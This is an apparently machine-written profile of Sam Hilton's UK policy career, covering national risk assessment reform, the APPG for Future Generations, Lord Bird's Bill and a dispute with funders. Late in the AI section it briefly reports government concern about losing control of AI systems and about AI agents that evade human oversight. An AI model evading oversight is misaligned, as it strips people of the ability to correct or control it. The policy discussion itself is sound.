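# Sam Hilton on UK policy for extreme risks, including AI

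## Sam Hilton's career and the ideas behind his work

Sam Hilton is a British policy researcher and former civil servant who has spent much of his career working on how governments anticipate and prepare for catastrophes. He belongs to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. He writes as weeatquince on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Most of his policy work concerns the UK, where he has proposed changes to how the government assesses extreme risks, including risks from AI, and he ran a parliamentary group that advocated for future generations. He has also argued with other effective altruists about how to set priorities when the probabilities are unknown.

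### Career

In March 2022, on the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sam Hilton on Charity Entrepreneurship, Exploratory Altruism, and Longtermist Policy*, Hilton said he had come to effective altruism about ten years before. He spent much of the early part of that decade on Effective Altruism London, the movement's local group, which he founded and ran. Judging by the titles of weeatquince's forum posts, the job grew over time. The posts include a pub social in February 2015, a request for funding a year later, and a series of lessons from "a full-time community builder" in October 2017. Hilton also worked as Assistant Director of The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes effective giving.

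His roughly five years in the civil service overlapped with this. He later became an affiliate of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose biography of him highlights two postings. He led the team responsible for the UK's civil nuclear safety policy, and in the Treasury's Financial Stability team he put together the 2016 amendments to the Banking Reform Act. APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat* has nearly identical text, so the two pages are effectively one account, presumably Hilton's own.

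On the podcast, Hilton drew a lesson from working in government during austerity. He recalled auditors finding afterwards that departments had made cuts which raised later costs and undermined the government's own stated aims, and he called that simply bad policymaking. His later interests may also owe something to nuclear safety and financial stability, which both deal with rare and very expensive failures.

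In late 2018 the people then running the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations chose Hilton and Caroline Baylon, a researcher with a background in defence and foresight, to take over. *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (weeatquince, 2025), a post Hilton wrote in December 2025, is the fullest account of what followed and dates his start to March 2019. They started with about £30,000, with Hilton working four days a week and Baylon one. They also co-directed the Centre for Policy Foresight, the think tank that provided the group's secretariat, the staff who organise its events and research.

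By January 2021 money was short, and Hilton had failed to raise enough to expand the policy research. When another job came up in February, he cut his time on the group to one day a week. He worked at most that much until 2022 or 2023 (his own dates vary a little), and by the end of 2025 he had left completely. In the retrospective he is "still split" on whether he should have kept going, perhaps unpaid, though he thinks moving on probably let him achieve more.

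Hilton next worked at Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities. *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021), an essay collection that includes a chapter by Hilton, lists him as Deputy Director, and by March 2022 he was Research Director. The organisation chooses ideas before it finds founders. Hilton's team would pick a cause area, list hundreds of possible projects in it, and narrow the list through research to a few to recommend. Would-be founders then joined an eight-week programme. For the first five weeks they did practical tasks in twos and threes, partly to learn and partly to find out whom they could work with. In the last three weeks, staff matched them with a co-founder and an idea, and they wrote a plan for a network of seed funders. The largest grants were nearly $200,000.

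One charity this system produced is the Lead Exposure Elimination Project. Hilton said that within a couple of months of starting, it had persuaded Malawi's government to plan the removal of lead from paint. By his own figures, two fifths of the charities do very well, two fifths stay small or prove hard to measure, and one fifth close within 24 months. He admitted to "some sort of bias" in explaining the success rate.

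Charity Entrepreneurship worked mostly on global health, development and animals. Hilton said he thought it should also be willing to consider projects to reduce existential risk. The organisation is now called Ambitious Impact (AIM) and keeps the old name for its incubation programme. Charity Entrepreneurship's *About CE* lists Morgan Fairless as the current research director.

Hilton has also worked with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), which EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* describes as an independent think tank that works with governments on AI and biosecurity. Under its former name, Alpenglow, it was one of the bodies whose policy work Hilton's parliamentary group supported in 2019 and 2020. He then co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on the UK's resilience to extreme risks, with CLTR's co-founder Angus Mercer, the philosopher Toby Ord and eight others. CLTR also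 did some of the later work of getting ministers to act on recommendations that Hilton's group had helped bring about, as weeatquince acknowledges.

Hilton now works in animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, whose *Animal Welfare* listed him as the department's Acting Director in June 2026. Rethink Priorities, founded in 2018, researches neglected opportunities to do good across several causes. Its animal department works on farmed fish, shrimp, insects and wild animals. In April the staff list in *About Us* still showed Daniela Waldhorn as Director of Animal Welfare and did not include Hilton, so he probably took up the post that spring.

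### Ideas from effective altruism

Effective altruists want to compare very different ways of doing good, such as distributing malaria nets and planning for pandemics. They usually use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two projects. A flood barrier will certainly save 100 lives. A laboratory safety programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a pandemic that would kill a million people, and otherwise does nothing. The programme's expected value is 1,000,000 × 1/1,000, or 1,000 lives, which is ten times the barrier's. But if the real chance is 1 in 100,000, the programme's expected value is only 10 lives, a tenth of the barrier's. The two projects are equal at 1 in 10,000, and it is hard to imagine what evidence an official could use to work out whether the real chance is higher or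 lower than that.

Hilton objects to relying on such calculations when the probabilities are guesswork, but he has no general dislike of numbers. At Charity Entrepreneurship, his team estimated the percentage chance that a policy would happen without a campaign. They looked for ideas somewhere in the middle, where a campaign might raise the chance from 10% to 70%. Those estimates are guesses too, but they can be based on evidence, such as whether other countries have already adopted the policy or whether politicians have raised it but never got round to it.

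The stakes in these calculations become enormous under longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Cargill and John's collection includes one of the stronger versions, by the philosophers Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, who argue that if future people matter as much as present people and there may be vastly more of them, improving the long-run future matters far more than anything that only improves the world today. This is why longtermists give attention to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Even a tiny reduction in such a risk can have a huge expected value, because the calculation multiplies the small change in probability by the value of everything that would be lost.

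Hilton more often talks about extreme risks, a much wider class than threats to human survival. In his evidence to Parliament, he defines an extreme risk as one that could kill thousands, harm tens of thousands or do major lasting damage. A bad pandemic would easily qualify, even if it didn't threaten the species.

On the podcast, Hilton seemed to want his policy proposals to stand up without longtermist philosophy. He gave two reasons for making government think further ahead. The first, which he drew from austerity, was that officials who ignore the future make decisions that fail even on their own terms, and pay to fix problems they could have prevented. He linked the second to "patient longtermism", the idea that the most dangerous period may be decades or centuries away. If so, it makes sense to build institutions now that are good at noticing new threats. He thought that reforms against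 short-termism were probably "just as well justified" by the interests of people alive today, and that anyone who wants results that map directly onto longtermist concerns should work on specific risks instead.

The second argument depends on how much danger comes from sources nobody has identified, which Hilton rates higher than most people do. Asked about the biggest risks of the century, he put unknown risks first "by a significant margin". He recalled that Ord had ranked them second, behind AI and level with pandemics. Hilton's evidence was the poor record of earlier guesses. He said that people fifty years ago would probably not have named today's main worries, and that when he joined effective altruism its members were talking about nanotechnology as well as AI. This is a reasonable argument for humility, but it doesn't show that unknown risks outrank known ones, because the biggest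 risk could already be on an incomplete list.

The interviewers noticed that AI had not come up much and asked why. Hilton replied that the group did work on it and had an event on AI policy the following week. He said he gave it less attention because the policy openings seemed less tractable "right now" than general risk management or pandemic prevention, where COVID-19 had created demand. He was talking about Britain in early 2022, and had been writing about AI policy on the forum since August 2019.

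### Parliament and the government's risk lists

Hilton told the podcast that he had two goals in UK policy. The first was that within ten years the UK should lead the world in resilience to extreme risks and champion the subject abroad. The second was to help build long-term thinking into how government makes policy generally. He pursued both mainly through an all-party parliamentary group.

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal cross-party group of UK MPs and members of the House of Lords. In his chapter for Cargill and John, Hilton notes that there are APPGs on everything from American football to zoos. They have a recognised status in Parliament but no public funding, and charities or companies pay for many of the more active ones. They have no formal powers, so they cannot pass laws or make ministers answer questions. They can hold events, run inquiries and brief their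 members, who may then use their own powers as individual parliamentarians. Two Cambridge students, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, set up the APPG for Future Generations in October 2017 with CSER's support. Hilton was still a civil servant when they first asked him for advice, and he doubts that he was much help.

The first of his two goals led Hilton to two government documents. The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the government's internal assessment of the main risks facing the country, and the National Risk Register (NRR) is its published version. Outsiders have to judge the NSRA largely by reading the NRR. When Hilton went through the register again in December 2025, he found no entry for AI risk or for super-volcanoes. He could not tell whether officials had overlooked them, since the unpublished assessment might cover risks that the register leaves out. He criticises the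 system for coping badly with disasters that are very unlikely or have no recent precedent.

The laboratory safety calculation also fails in those cases. Flood planners have decades of records, but nobody has a comparable record for an engineered pandemic or a catastrophe caused by AI, and there can't be one for a danger that no one has thought of yet. Researchers use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes that matter. Ministries face it when deciding what to plan for, as do philanthropists when deciding what to fund, and Hilton has spent years arguing with people in both positions. The common question in his work is how institutions should prepare for disasters whose likelihood nobody can estimate well.

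## Reforming how the UK government assesses extreme risks, including AI

Hilton and Caroline Baylon began studying the government's risk assessment before COVID-19. They interviewed twelve current and former civil servants, from bodies including the Cabinet Office, the Ministry of Defence and Public Health England. Most of the interviews took place in 2019, according to the APPG for Future Generations' *Our research*. After the pandemic began, they compared what they had heard with the government's pandemic plans, and they published *Risk management in the UK* in November 2020. Hilton developed the argument in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, sent in February 2021 to a House of Lords committee that he had helped to campaign for.

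Hilton had been blunter in July 2020, when he, Toby Ord and Haydn Belfield sent a Commons committee a joint submission from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Belfield was a project manager, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Ord's institute at Oxford. They called the government's process unfit for purpose. By February, Hilton was telling the Lords that the process was very good compared with other countries'. His list of faults had hardly changed, so the difference seems to be mostly in tone.

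### Faults in the assessment

In the NSRA, each risk is assigned to a government department. The department describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. It then estimates how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do. When Hilton was writing, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a Cabinet Office team, compiled the results, and planners across government used them to decide what to prepare for.

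In 2019 the government began assessing risks two years ahead instead of five. Hilton thought two years far too short for dangers that build up slowly. Suppose a new technology can do no serious damage for four years, but after that carries a 3% chance of disaster every year. Assessors looking two years ahead would put the risk at zero this year and next, and would first notice it with less than two years left to prepare. Hilton's own example was disinformation, which the government added to the public register in 2020, after it had led to attacks on 5G equipment. Politicians were partly to blame for the short horizon. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Future of Humanity Institute submission, they had not used the long-range material that researchers compiled for them, so officials had little reason to keep producing it.

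The NSRA also left out anything less likely than a 1 in 100,000 year event. Yet an event at that threshold that killed ten million people would amount to an average of 100 deaths a year. Hilton added that preparing for some of these disasters could be cheap. If a super-volcano stopped food production worldwide, for instance, people could eat mushrooms and bacteria grown on wood, provided someone had stockpiled the spores. He also thought the threshold was lax by the standards of nuclear safety. A more basic problem is that the rule only works if somebody can estimate the likelihood. When assessors can't tell a 1 in 10,000 year catastrophe from a 1 in a million year one, whether the government considers it at all depends on a guess.

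Where assessors did estimate likelihoods, they relied heavily on recent events. They added volcanic ash as a risk in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although evidence from the 1700s already suggested that such an event was highly probable. They based pandemic estimates on the 1918 flu, SARS and Ebola, but not on plague or the nineteenth-century cholera pandemics.

Hilton also found that the "worst cases" partly reflected what the government thought it could cope with. He quoted the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, who told MPs in 2011 that the real worst case for a pandemic was a bird flu that spread between people and killed 60% of those who caught it. Planners thought this "almost unpreparable for", so they based their scenario on the 1918 flu, which they considered reasonable for the NHS to plan for. That is a defensible way to decide what to plan for, but officials then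 used the same scenarios to compare the size of different risks. A scenario already reduced to something manageable can't show how large the danger is.

The 2020 register's financial crisis scenario shows how inaccurate the results could be. Hilton thought it looked 10 times less likely and 10,000 times less harmful than the crisis in other government estimates. Those estimates put the cost at 63% of GDP, or about £1.2 trillion, and a ten-thousandth of that is £120 million.

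In guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Cabinet Office explains that giving every risk a "challenging yet plausible" scenario stops assessors from comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. The aim is sound, but two departments could follow that wording and still pick scenarios that aren't equally unlikely. Hilton suggested copying companies that write two scenarios for each risk. The first shows the damage if nobody managed the risk, and executives use it to compare risks. The second shows the damage that would remain after precautions, so they can see how much they are choosing to accept.

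His last major complaint was about the impact scale, which he summarised for the Lords:

| Score | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | up to £10 million |
| 2 | 9–40 | £10 million–£100 million |
| 3 | 41–200 | £100 million–£1 billion |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | £1 billion–£10 billion |
| 5 | 1,000+ | £10 billion+ |

The upper limit for deaths rises fivefold at each level, from 8 to 40, 200 and 1,000. If the pattern continued, the limits for levels 5 to 8 would be 5,000, 25,000, 125,000 and 625,000. COVID-19 had killed more than 100,000 people in the UK when Hilton wrote, which is why he put it at 7 or 8. Costs rise tenfold at each level, so the 2008–09 financial crisis, at over £1 trillion, would also be a 7. On the real scale both score 5, as does an accident that kills 1,500 people. Hilton accepted that officials were not ignoring the largest disasters, but a minister comparing scores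 could not have told from them how much larger those disasters were.

### Planning for influenza

In the 2017 National Risk Register, the government estimated that an emerging infectious disease, the category that COVID-19 belongs to, could cause "up to 100 fatalities", which would be a 3 on the scale above. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the government's list of accidents and natural hazards, and the health department planned for it in detail.

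Hilton blamed the gaps in the NSRA for the mistake, but they can't all have contributed. The government adopted the two-year horizon in 2019, too late to affect the 2017 figure, and emerging diseases were already in the register, so they had passed the likelihood threshold. Two other faults explain more of the mistake. Assessors seem to have based the estimate on SARS and Ebola, which countries had contained. They also treated any disease that infects most of the population as a kind of influenza, so nobody was responsible for other diseases that spread like flu.

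Hilton, Ord and Belfield proposed sorting diseases by how easily they can be contained and how deadly they are. One scenario would cover diseases that spread too easily to contain and kill a small share of those infected, and they warned that such a disease need not be influenza. COVID-19 fits that description. Another would cover diseases like Ebola, which kill a large share but can be contained. The last would cover diseases like the Black Death, which spread uncontrolled and kill a large share. As far as they could tell, the government had no plans for this last scenario.

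A better estimate might not have been enough, because even the plan for influenza, which had the highest priority, was weak and offered few options. The 2011 strategy discussed isolating the ill and possibly closing schools, but not lockdowns. The government expected to have a flu vaccine within four to six months of a pandemic starting. It relied partly on "just in time" contracts for protective equipment, and these failed when every country wanted the same supplies at once.

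Some of this is hindsight. Officials told Hilton and Baylon that the 2017 estimates were justifiable given the evidence at the time. Hilton disagreed, citing a 2016 World Economic Forum report that warned a disease like SARS could kill tens of millions. The National Audit Office (2021), Parliament's spending watchdog, concluded that the UK government, like many others, had been "underprepared for a pandemic like COVID-19".

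### A Chief Risk Officer and changes to the civil service

In 2021 the Cabinet Office helped departments to understand their risks, and the Emergency Planning College trained them to respond to disasters. But Hilton found no central system for checking the quality of departments' plans or holding departments to account, and no pool of experts to help them write better plans.

His main proposal was a government Chief Risk Officer. The idea comes from companies that use "three lines of defence". The first line is managers, who deal with the risks in their own work. The second is a chief risk officer on the board, who runs the risk assessment and makes sure managers act on it. The third is auditors with some independence, who check that the system works. Hilton wanted departments to keep responsibility for their own risks, while the officer's unit carried out assessments free of political pressure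 and helped departments write flexible plans. The unit would also make a minister responsible for acting on each risk and hold ministers to account for the quality of their plans. The July 2020 submission added that the unit should ideally report to Parliament and an independent audit body.

Hilton's models for the unit's independence included the Office for Budget Responsibility and the Committee on Climate Change. Both publish their work, which makes it awkward for ministers to ignore them. But much of a risk officer's work would be secret, so a minister could disregard it without the public knowing. Hilton's call for outside review would help a little. He noted that Switzerland sends its national risk assessment to a research institute for a second opinion, and that Norway consults widely. He also wanted the government to publish more numbers, since he and Baylon could criticise the estimate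 of 100 deaths only because it was public.

Interviewees raised several problems with the civil service itself. Ministers cared most about risks that might happen while they were in office. Officials struggled to get a hearing for any danger that was not concrete and imminent, and departments had cut back on prevention during austerity. Hilton proposed a risk unit with some independence from ministers to address the problem of short ministerial terms. The July 2020 submission also suggests protecting budgets so that spending doesn't fall a few years after each disaster. To deal with departmental silos, he wanted shared expertise and a central team strong enough to challenge departments that exaggerated or played down a risk for their own ends. He also wanted civil servants trained to work with uncertainty.

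The interviewees wanted experts who stayed in post for a long time, but none of the recommendations explains how to keep them. Hilton did find some good planning inside government, such as the Thames Estuary 2100 flood plan, which planners can adjust as the sea rises.

Other researchers close to Hilton were promoting the same structure. A working paper from the Future of Humanity Institute (2021) proposed eight risk units within departments, a Chief Risk Officer and an independent National Extreme Risk Institute. It estimated that a minimal version would cost £8.26 million. Ord's *Written evidence (RSK0033)* to the Lords committee proposed a similar plan, with a deputy national security adviser in place of the Chief Risk Officer. In both plans, the departmental units would cover AI safety, among other areas.

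Ord and Mercer were lead authors of *Future Proof* (2021), a CLTR report that Hilton contributed to. It is safer to credit the report's AI proposals to them than to Hilton, whose own recommendations to Parliament didn't single out AI.

### What had changed by 2026

Looking back in December 2025, weeatquince wrote that the UK had made "incremental, although not transformative" changes. He thought risk assessment had improved noticeably but accountability had improved very little, and he saw no public change to the rules on spending for long-term resilience. He also warned that much of the activity was hidden from outsiders.

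The public register has grown. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) counted 89 risks in that year's edition, up from 38 in 2020. The total reached 95 in July 2026, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). But the Centre noted that many of the risks in the 2023 edition had previously appeared only in the confidential assessment, so much of the increase from 2020 to 2023 shows greater openness, not necessarily better risk assessment.

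Hilton was also right that officials now look further ahead, but only for some risks. They assess accidents and natural hazards over five years, and malicious threats, such as cyber attacks, over two. The period is shorter for malicious threats because they can change much faster.

He was probably wrong that the government had reduced its reliance on reasonable worst-case scenarios. The 2026 guide still uses them, with almost the same definition he criticised in 2021. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report, confirms that every risk in the NSRA has one. The method may change soon, because officials are considering using several scenarios and plan to introduce the results of their review from 2027. The five-point impact scale is also still in use. The lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2%, so a 1 in 600 chance gets the same score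 as a 1 in 100,000 chance.

The biggest improvement is in pandemic planning. The UK government now plans for "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. It gives this a 5–25% likelihood and the highest impact score, and assumes that up to half the population could fall ill. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that the earlier scenario was based on influenza and says its approach now includes all five routes of transmission.

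Hilton found no evidence that the government had kept its 2023 promise to invite outside experts to challenge the NSRA. The Cabinet Office now says that panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, review the risks. In December 2025 it piloted independent checks on the government's crisis plans. It also set up a team to look for weaknesses in the government's assessment of its own ability to respond. This is the Cabinet Office's own account of its work, but it is more specific than the 2023 promise.

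Accountability has changed less. Departments still lead on their own risks, and the five new Chief Resilience Officers work in local partnerships, not across Whitehall. In November 2026 the National Audit Office's *Risk management in government* found that most progress had been in tools and processes. It also found that public bodies varied widely in whether they used risk management to make decisions and in how they handled risks that cut across organisations. The report also covered everyday problems such as fraud and failing projects, but Hilton had complained of similar unevenness in 2021.

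Hilton can't take credit for all the improvements. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* describes a Royal Academy of Engineering review that also contributed to the 2023 changes, and COVID-19 had given the government an obvious reason to act.

### AI in the risk register

AI is a small part of Hilton's policy writing. In 2020 he doubted that anyone had shown AI policy to be a better use of effort than other policy work. But his criticisms of the NSRA apply to AI. He told the Lords that a two-year horizon would miss risks from new technologies. No one could say with confidence whether an AI catastrophe fell above or below the likelihood threshold, either.

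Although weeatquince found no AI entry in the public register in December 2025, he thought the UK was "acting as if AI risk is real", for example by funding AI safety research. He also noted that AI appeared in the National Security Strategy and in the government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a 2025 assessment of longer-term problems.

The register mentioned AI but did not treat it as an emergency. Tech Monitor reported that AI first appeared in the 2023 edition. In February 2026 someone asked the Cabinet Office whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not commit to including them. He replied that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had a separate AI risk register that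 included loss of control.

In July 2026, the UK government kept AI in the category of chronic risks, which it defines as long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. It assesses these risks differently from sudden emergencies. Departments must also consider how AI could make other risks worse, for example by automating cyber attacks. The new technology entries that the government highlighted in the July edition cover IT failures, data infrastructure and cyber attacks, but not losing control of an AI system.

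Loss of control doesn't fit well in that category, because it could happen suddenly. The government seems to recognise this elsewhere. In an October announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office warned that a major incident involving AI agents, which can carry out complex tasks with little human supervision, could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are working on how to respond to such incidents. Ministers are also considering whether to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight. This supports Hilton's view that the government takes AI risk seriously, although much of the work is still at the planning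 stage.

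## Campaigning in Parliament for future generations

Much of Hilton's case for risk reform dates from when he ran the secretariat of the APPG for Future Generations. The group grew out of a student project on how other countries' political systems represent future generations. CSER counted 18 MPs and peers at the group's launch in Parliament in January 2018, including the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees. The group had 23 members when Hilton and Baylon took over in March 2019, and 108 by June 2021.

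APPG for Future Generations reported that in its first 15 months under them the group held 11 events and cost £38,000, which paid for about one full-time employee. *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) covers the 13 months to June 2021, when the group spent £63,500 and held 13 events, all online because of the pandemic. The money paid for Hilton, Baylon and Natasha Brian, a junior colleague who joined in spring 2020, to work the equivalent of 1.7 full-time jobs between them.

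The membership figure is weak evidence of engagement because joining takes an MP very little effort, so attendance is a better measure. The median event in 2021 drew 13 parliamentarians, and the secretariat thought seven MPs were highly engaged. The group was cross-party, and its members included 38 from Labour and 29 Conservatives. It fell short of its aim of recruiting a tenth of all MPs and peers, and it met 59% of its targets overall, when it had hoped to meet 80%.

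### The Lords committee and the unpublished inquiry

The group's first success was the House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning, which Hilton later sent evidence to. According to *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, Founders Pledge's recommendation to donors, Rees called for the committee with the group's support. The Lords agreed in 2020, as Hilton was finishing his first impact report. weeatquince (2020), in *APPG on Future Generations impact report*, wrote that the decision had moved the group from "having almost no impact" to "having some impact", but that he couldn't judge whether they had done well or been lucky.

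The group's own inquiry into how the government makes long-term policy went less well. Five MPs and three peers steered it, and the witnesses included former heads of the civil service, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre and the economist Angus Deaton. Brian and Hilton had planned to publish the findings in early 2021, but the group extended the inquiry to hear more speakers. It then missed three other targets that depended on publication: getting national press coverage, meeting with the Cabinet Office, and getting the government to adopt at least one of the inquiry's ideas.

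Founders Pledge later said the report would be published soon and mentioned plans to get its recommendations into party manifestos for the 2024 election, but the report never appeared. In December 2025 weeatquince still thought the near-final draft was very good, though it had become dated, and Baylon planned to rewrite it.

### Lord Bird's Bill

The secretariat spent about 35% of its time on campaigns, and most of that on the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill. Lord Bird, founder of *The Big Issue* magazine and co-chair of the group, sponsored the Bill. It would have required ministers to consult the public on national wellbeing goals, and public bodies to work towards those goals and publish assessments of how their decisions affected future generations. The Bill also proposed a Commission for Future Generations and a regular report on risks over at least the next 25 years. Bird's team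 took much of the Bill from a 2015 Welsh law.

It was a private member's bill, introduced by an individual parliamentarian without government backing. Few of these become law. In March 2020 the government said it could not support the Bill "as it stands", so the secretariat helped to redesign it to appeal to Conservatives, who had a large majority. During a "Wellbeing Week" in January 2021, 66 MPs from eight parties dropped in on short meetings with young supporters. The secretariat also introduced the campaign to Simon Fell, a Conservative MP, who took up a version of the Bill in the Commons in June 2021.

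Only three peers spoke against the Bill at its second reading in the Lords. Baroness Watkins backed its principles but worried that so much detail could constrain future governments (Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Debate* (2021)). The Bill had its third reading in February 2022 and went to the Commons, according to FDSD's *Wellbeing of Future Generations*. It didn't become law, and Bird reintroduced it in the Lords that July.

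A month after the third reading, Larks and Myers (2022) argued in *Concerns with the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the Bill could harm the people it was meant to protect. They shared its aims but thought its duties were dangerously vague. The Bill would have required public bodies to meet present needs "without compromising" the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Read literally, that could rule out a railway that destroyed a small patch of woodland, even if future passengers gained far more than they lost. Judges would have had the final say, and Larks and Myers thought them poorly equipped to weigh such trade-offs.

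They expected opponents of new infrastructure to use these duties to block it. In Wales, they said, the 2015 law had led to the cancellation of a road whose projected benefits were 2.2 times its costs, and then to a halt in road investment. This is an example of such a law stopping construction, but whether stopping the road was a mistake depends on what the projection counted as a cost. They also feared that extra paperwork would slow emergency purchasing, as existing rules had done early in the pandemic, and that better-off people would dominate the public consultation. The operative clauses didn't mention existential risk.

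Hilton replied in the comments that he agreed with many of these points, including that there was no compelling evidence the Bill would work. But he thought the critics were treating a campaign tool as if it were about to become law. Bird's staff, who were not trained legal drafters, had deliberately made it a "shopping list" of ideas, because politicians like to support a bill with their own ideas in it. Hilton would have preferred something shorter, and he thought it absurd to have a new committee, a new commissioner, two existing bodies and the courts all overseeing the same duties. He still believed the Bill would do more good than harm. He said it deliberately didn't mention existential risk. He had added the section on risks himself, and CSER staff had advised him to write "global risks" instead.

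He also said that none of the criticisms addressed the core of the Bill. He argued that the UK has no coherent long-term strategy. The Bill would require the government to set long-term goals and each department to set intermediate objectives, and someone politically neutral would check progress. As evidence, Hilton said that long-term planning had gone well where Britain had bodies like the Climate Change Committee and the Bank of England.

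This answers the complaints about drafting better than it answers the main objection, that ordering a government to plan ahead doesn't make its plans any good. The critics pointed out that governments already make long-term plans, including decades of costly attempts to move jobs away from the most productive parts of the country. They wanted to try the duties out first, perhaps on a random selection of mayors. Hilton's own examples also have fairly narrow remits, which fits the critics' view that AI and pandemics may need different institutions. Both sides agreed on a Chief Risk Officer, and the critics recommended the version in *Future Proof*, from a part of the report that Hilton had written.

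### A commissioner for Scotland

The Bill had more success in Scotland, through Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP and one of the group's vice-chairs. After an event for parliamentarians, she said she wanted a similar law there. The secretariat introduced her to Sophie Howe, the Welsh Future Generations Commissioner, and helped draft a resolution, which the SNP conference passed by a large majority in November 2020. Brian and Hilton then brought Whitford together with charities such as Oxfam Scotland to build support.

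In its next manifesto, the party promised to make public bodies consider the long-term consequences of their decisions. It dropped "future generations" from the proposed law's title and called it the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development Bill, probably because the charities preferred that language. After the election, a Green minister took on responsibility for appointing a commissioner.

Progress then slowed. Respondents to a 2023 public consultation favoured a duty to think long-term but were divided over whether Scotland needed a commissioner. Sarah Boyack, a member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced her own bill. In December 2025 weeatquince thought the bill was unlikely to pass before the 2026 election.

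### Scoring the results

Hilton rated each success on three measures. Impact is low, medium or high, depending on how far the change moves an organisation towards its long-term goals. Attribution is the organisation's share of the work that outsiders did to bring the change about, so the shares add up to 100%. Counterfactual is the chance that the change would not have happened without the organisation. If ten organisations each took one essential step, each could claim a counterfactual of 100%, although their average attribution would be 10%.

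| Policy change | Measure | 2021 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to review risk assessment (2025 score also covers the Lords committee) | Impact | High | Medium |
| | Attribution | 85% | 50% |
| | Counterfactual | 67% | 67% |
| Scottish plans for a commissioner | Impact | Medium | Low |
| | Attribution | 95% | 45% |
| | Counterfactual | 95% | 95% |

The 2021 scores for the risk assessment promise mean that the group did 85% of the outside work, and that the government had a one-in-three chance of making the promise anyway. Brian and Hilton had some evidence for this. Cabinet Office staff emailed in November 2020 to say they would review their methods, and the government made the promise publicly in March 2021. The Deputy National Security Adviser also wrote to thank Hilton for contributing, so officials had clearly noticed the work.

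It is much harder to tell whether they would have acted without it. Before writing the paper, the secretariat would have put the chance of the change happening anyway at less than 10%. It raised that estimate to a third because its easy success suggested that officials might already have been planning a review.

By 2025 Hilton thought the reforms had achieved less than he had hoped, and he gave more credit to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and others who had pressed the government to act. The score fell from 85% to 50%, but the later score covered the Lords committee as well as the promise. Some of the fall may come from adding the committee, though the scores don't show how much.

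He cut the attribution for Scotland because other organisations had kept pressing since 2021. He left the counterfactual at 95%, which looks too high. The charities had enough influence in 2021 to get the title changed, so they might have won something similar by themselves. The original attribution of 95% also included Whitford's own work, since she belonged to the group.

Scoring like this is useful because it turns a vague claim of influence into one that other people can dispute, and because Hilton published lower scores four years later. But it isn't an independent check, because Hilton helped to choose the successes and set the percentages, then revised them himself, and one purpose of the 2021 report was to persuade funders. The impact score also measures progress towards an organisation's goals, not whether those goals are good, so a law that Larks and Myers considered harmful could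 still score high.

The group's claim to be cheap depends on the same judgements. Brian and Hilton put the cost of a major policy success at about £35,000. The costs in the two impact reports total £101,500, or about £34,000 for each of three successes. If the Scottish plans don't count, and the committee and the promise are one success, that success cost the full £101,500. That would still be a low price for better national risk assessment, if the group caused it. Neither figure includes the time of the parliamentarians, Bird's staff or the organisations that did the later work.

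### The dispute with funders

By June 2022 the group had received over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. The smaller sum came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to longtermist projects. Hilton criticised this backer that August in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* (2022).

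He argued that the fund invited applications for policy work but almost never paid for attempts to influence policy, especially new ones. The only such grant in its public reports was his own. He knew of five other applicants who had seemed competent but received no funding. Some applicants said the fund had told them that an anonymous person had vetoed their projects, or that the projects carried serious risks it couldn't specify.

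Hilton suspected that the real disagreement was about managing risk. Funders seemed to want very senior people whom they already knew. He thought senior people often brought political baggage, while junior ones could work without attracting attention. Refusing to fund a project was also risky, because it might miss an opportunity like the one COVID-19 had created. He also worried about funders consulting several experts and giving each a veto. If three experts each objected to a different third of the applications, the fund would reject all of them, even though each expert approved of most of them.

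Asya Bergal, who ran the fund, confirmed some of this. She said it regularly paid for policy research but had a much higher bar for projects that dealt with policymakers. It had made three such grants in the past year, two of them to new projects. Clumsy campaigners could push harmful policies, make an issue partisan, put officials off the whole subject or discourage better people from entering the field. She also said that the projects she remembered rejecting had little potential benefit. Many concerned AI, where she didn't think there were good concrete requests to make of policymakers.

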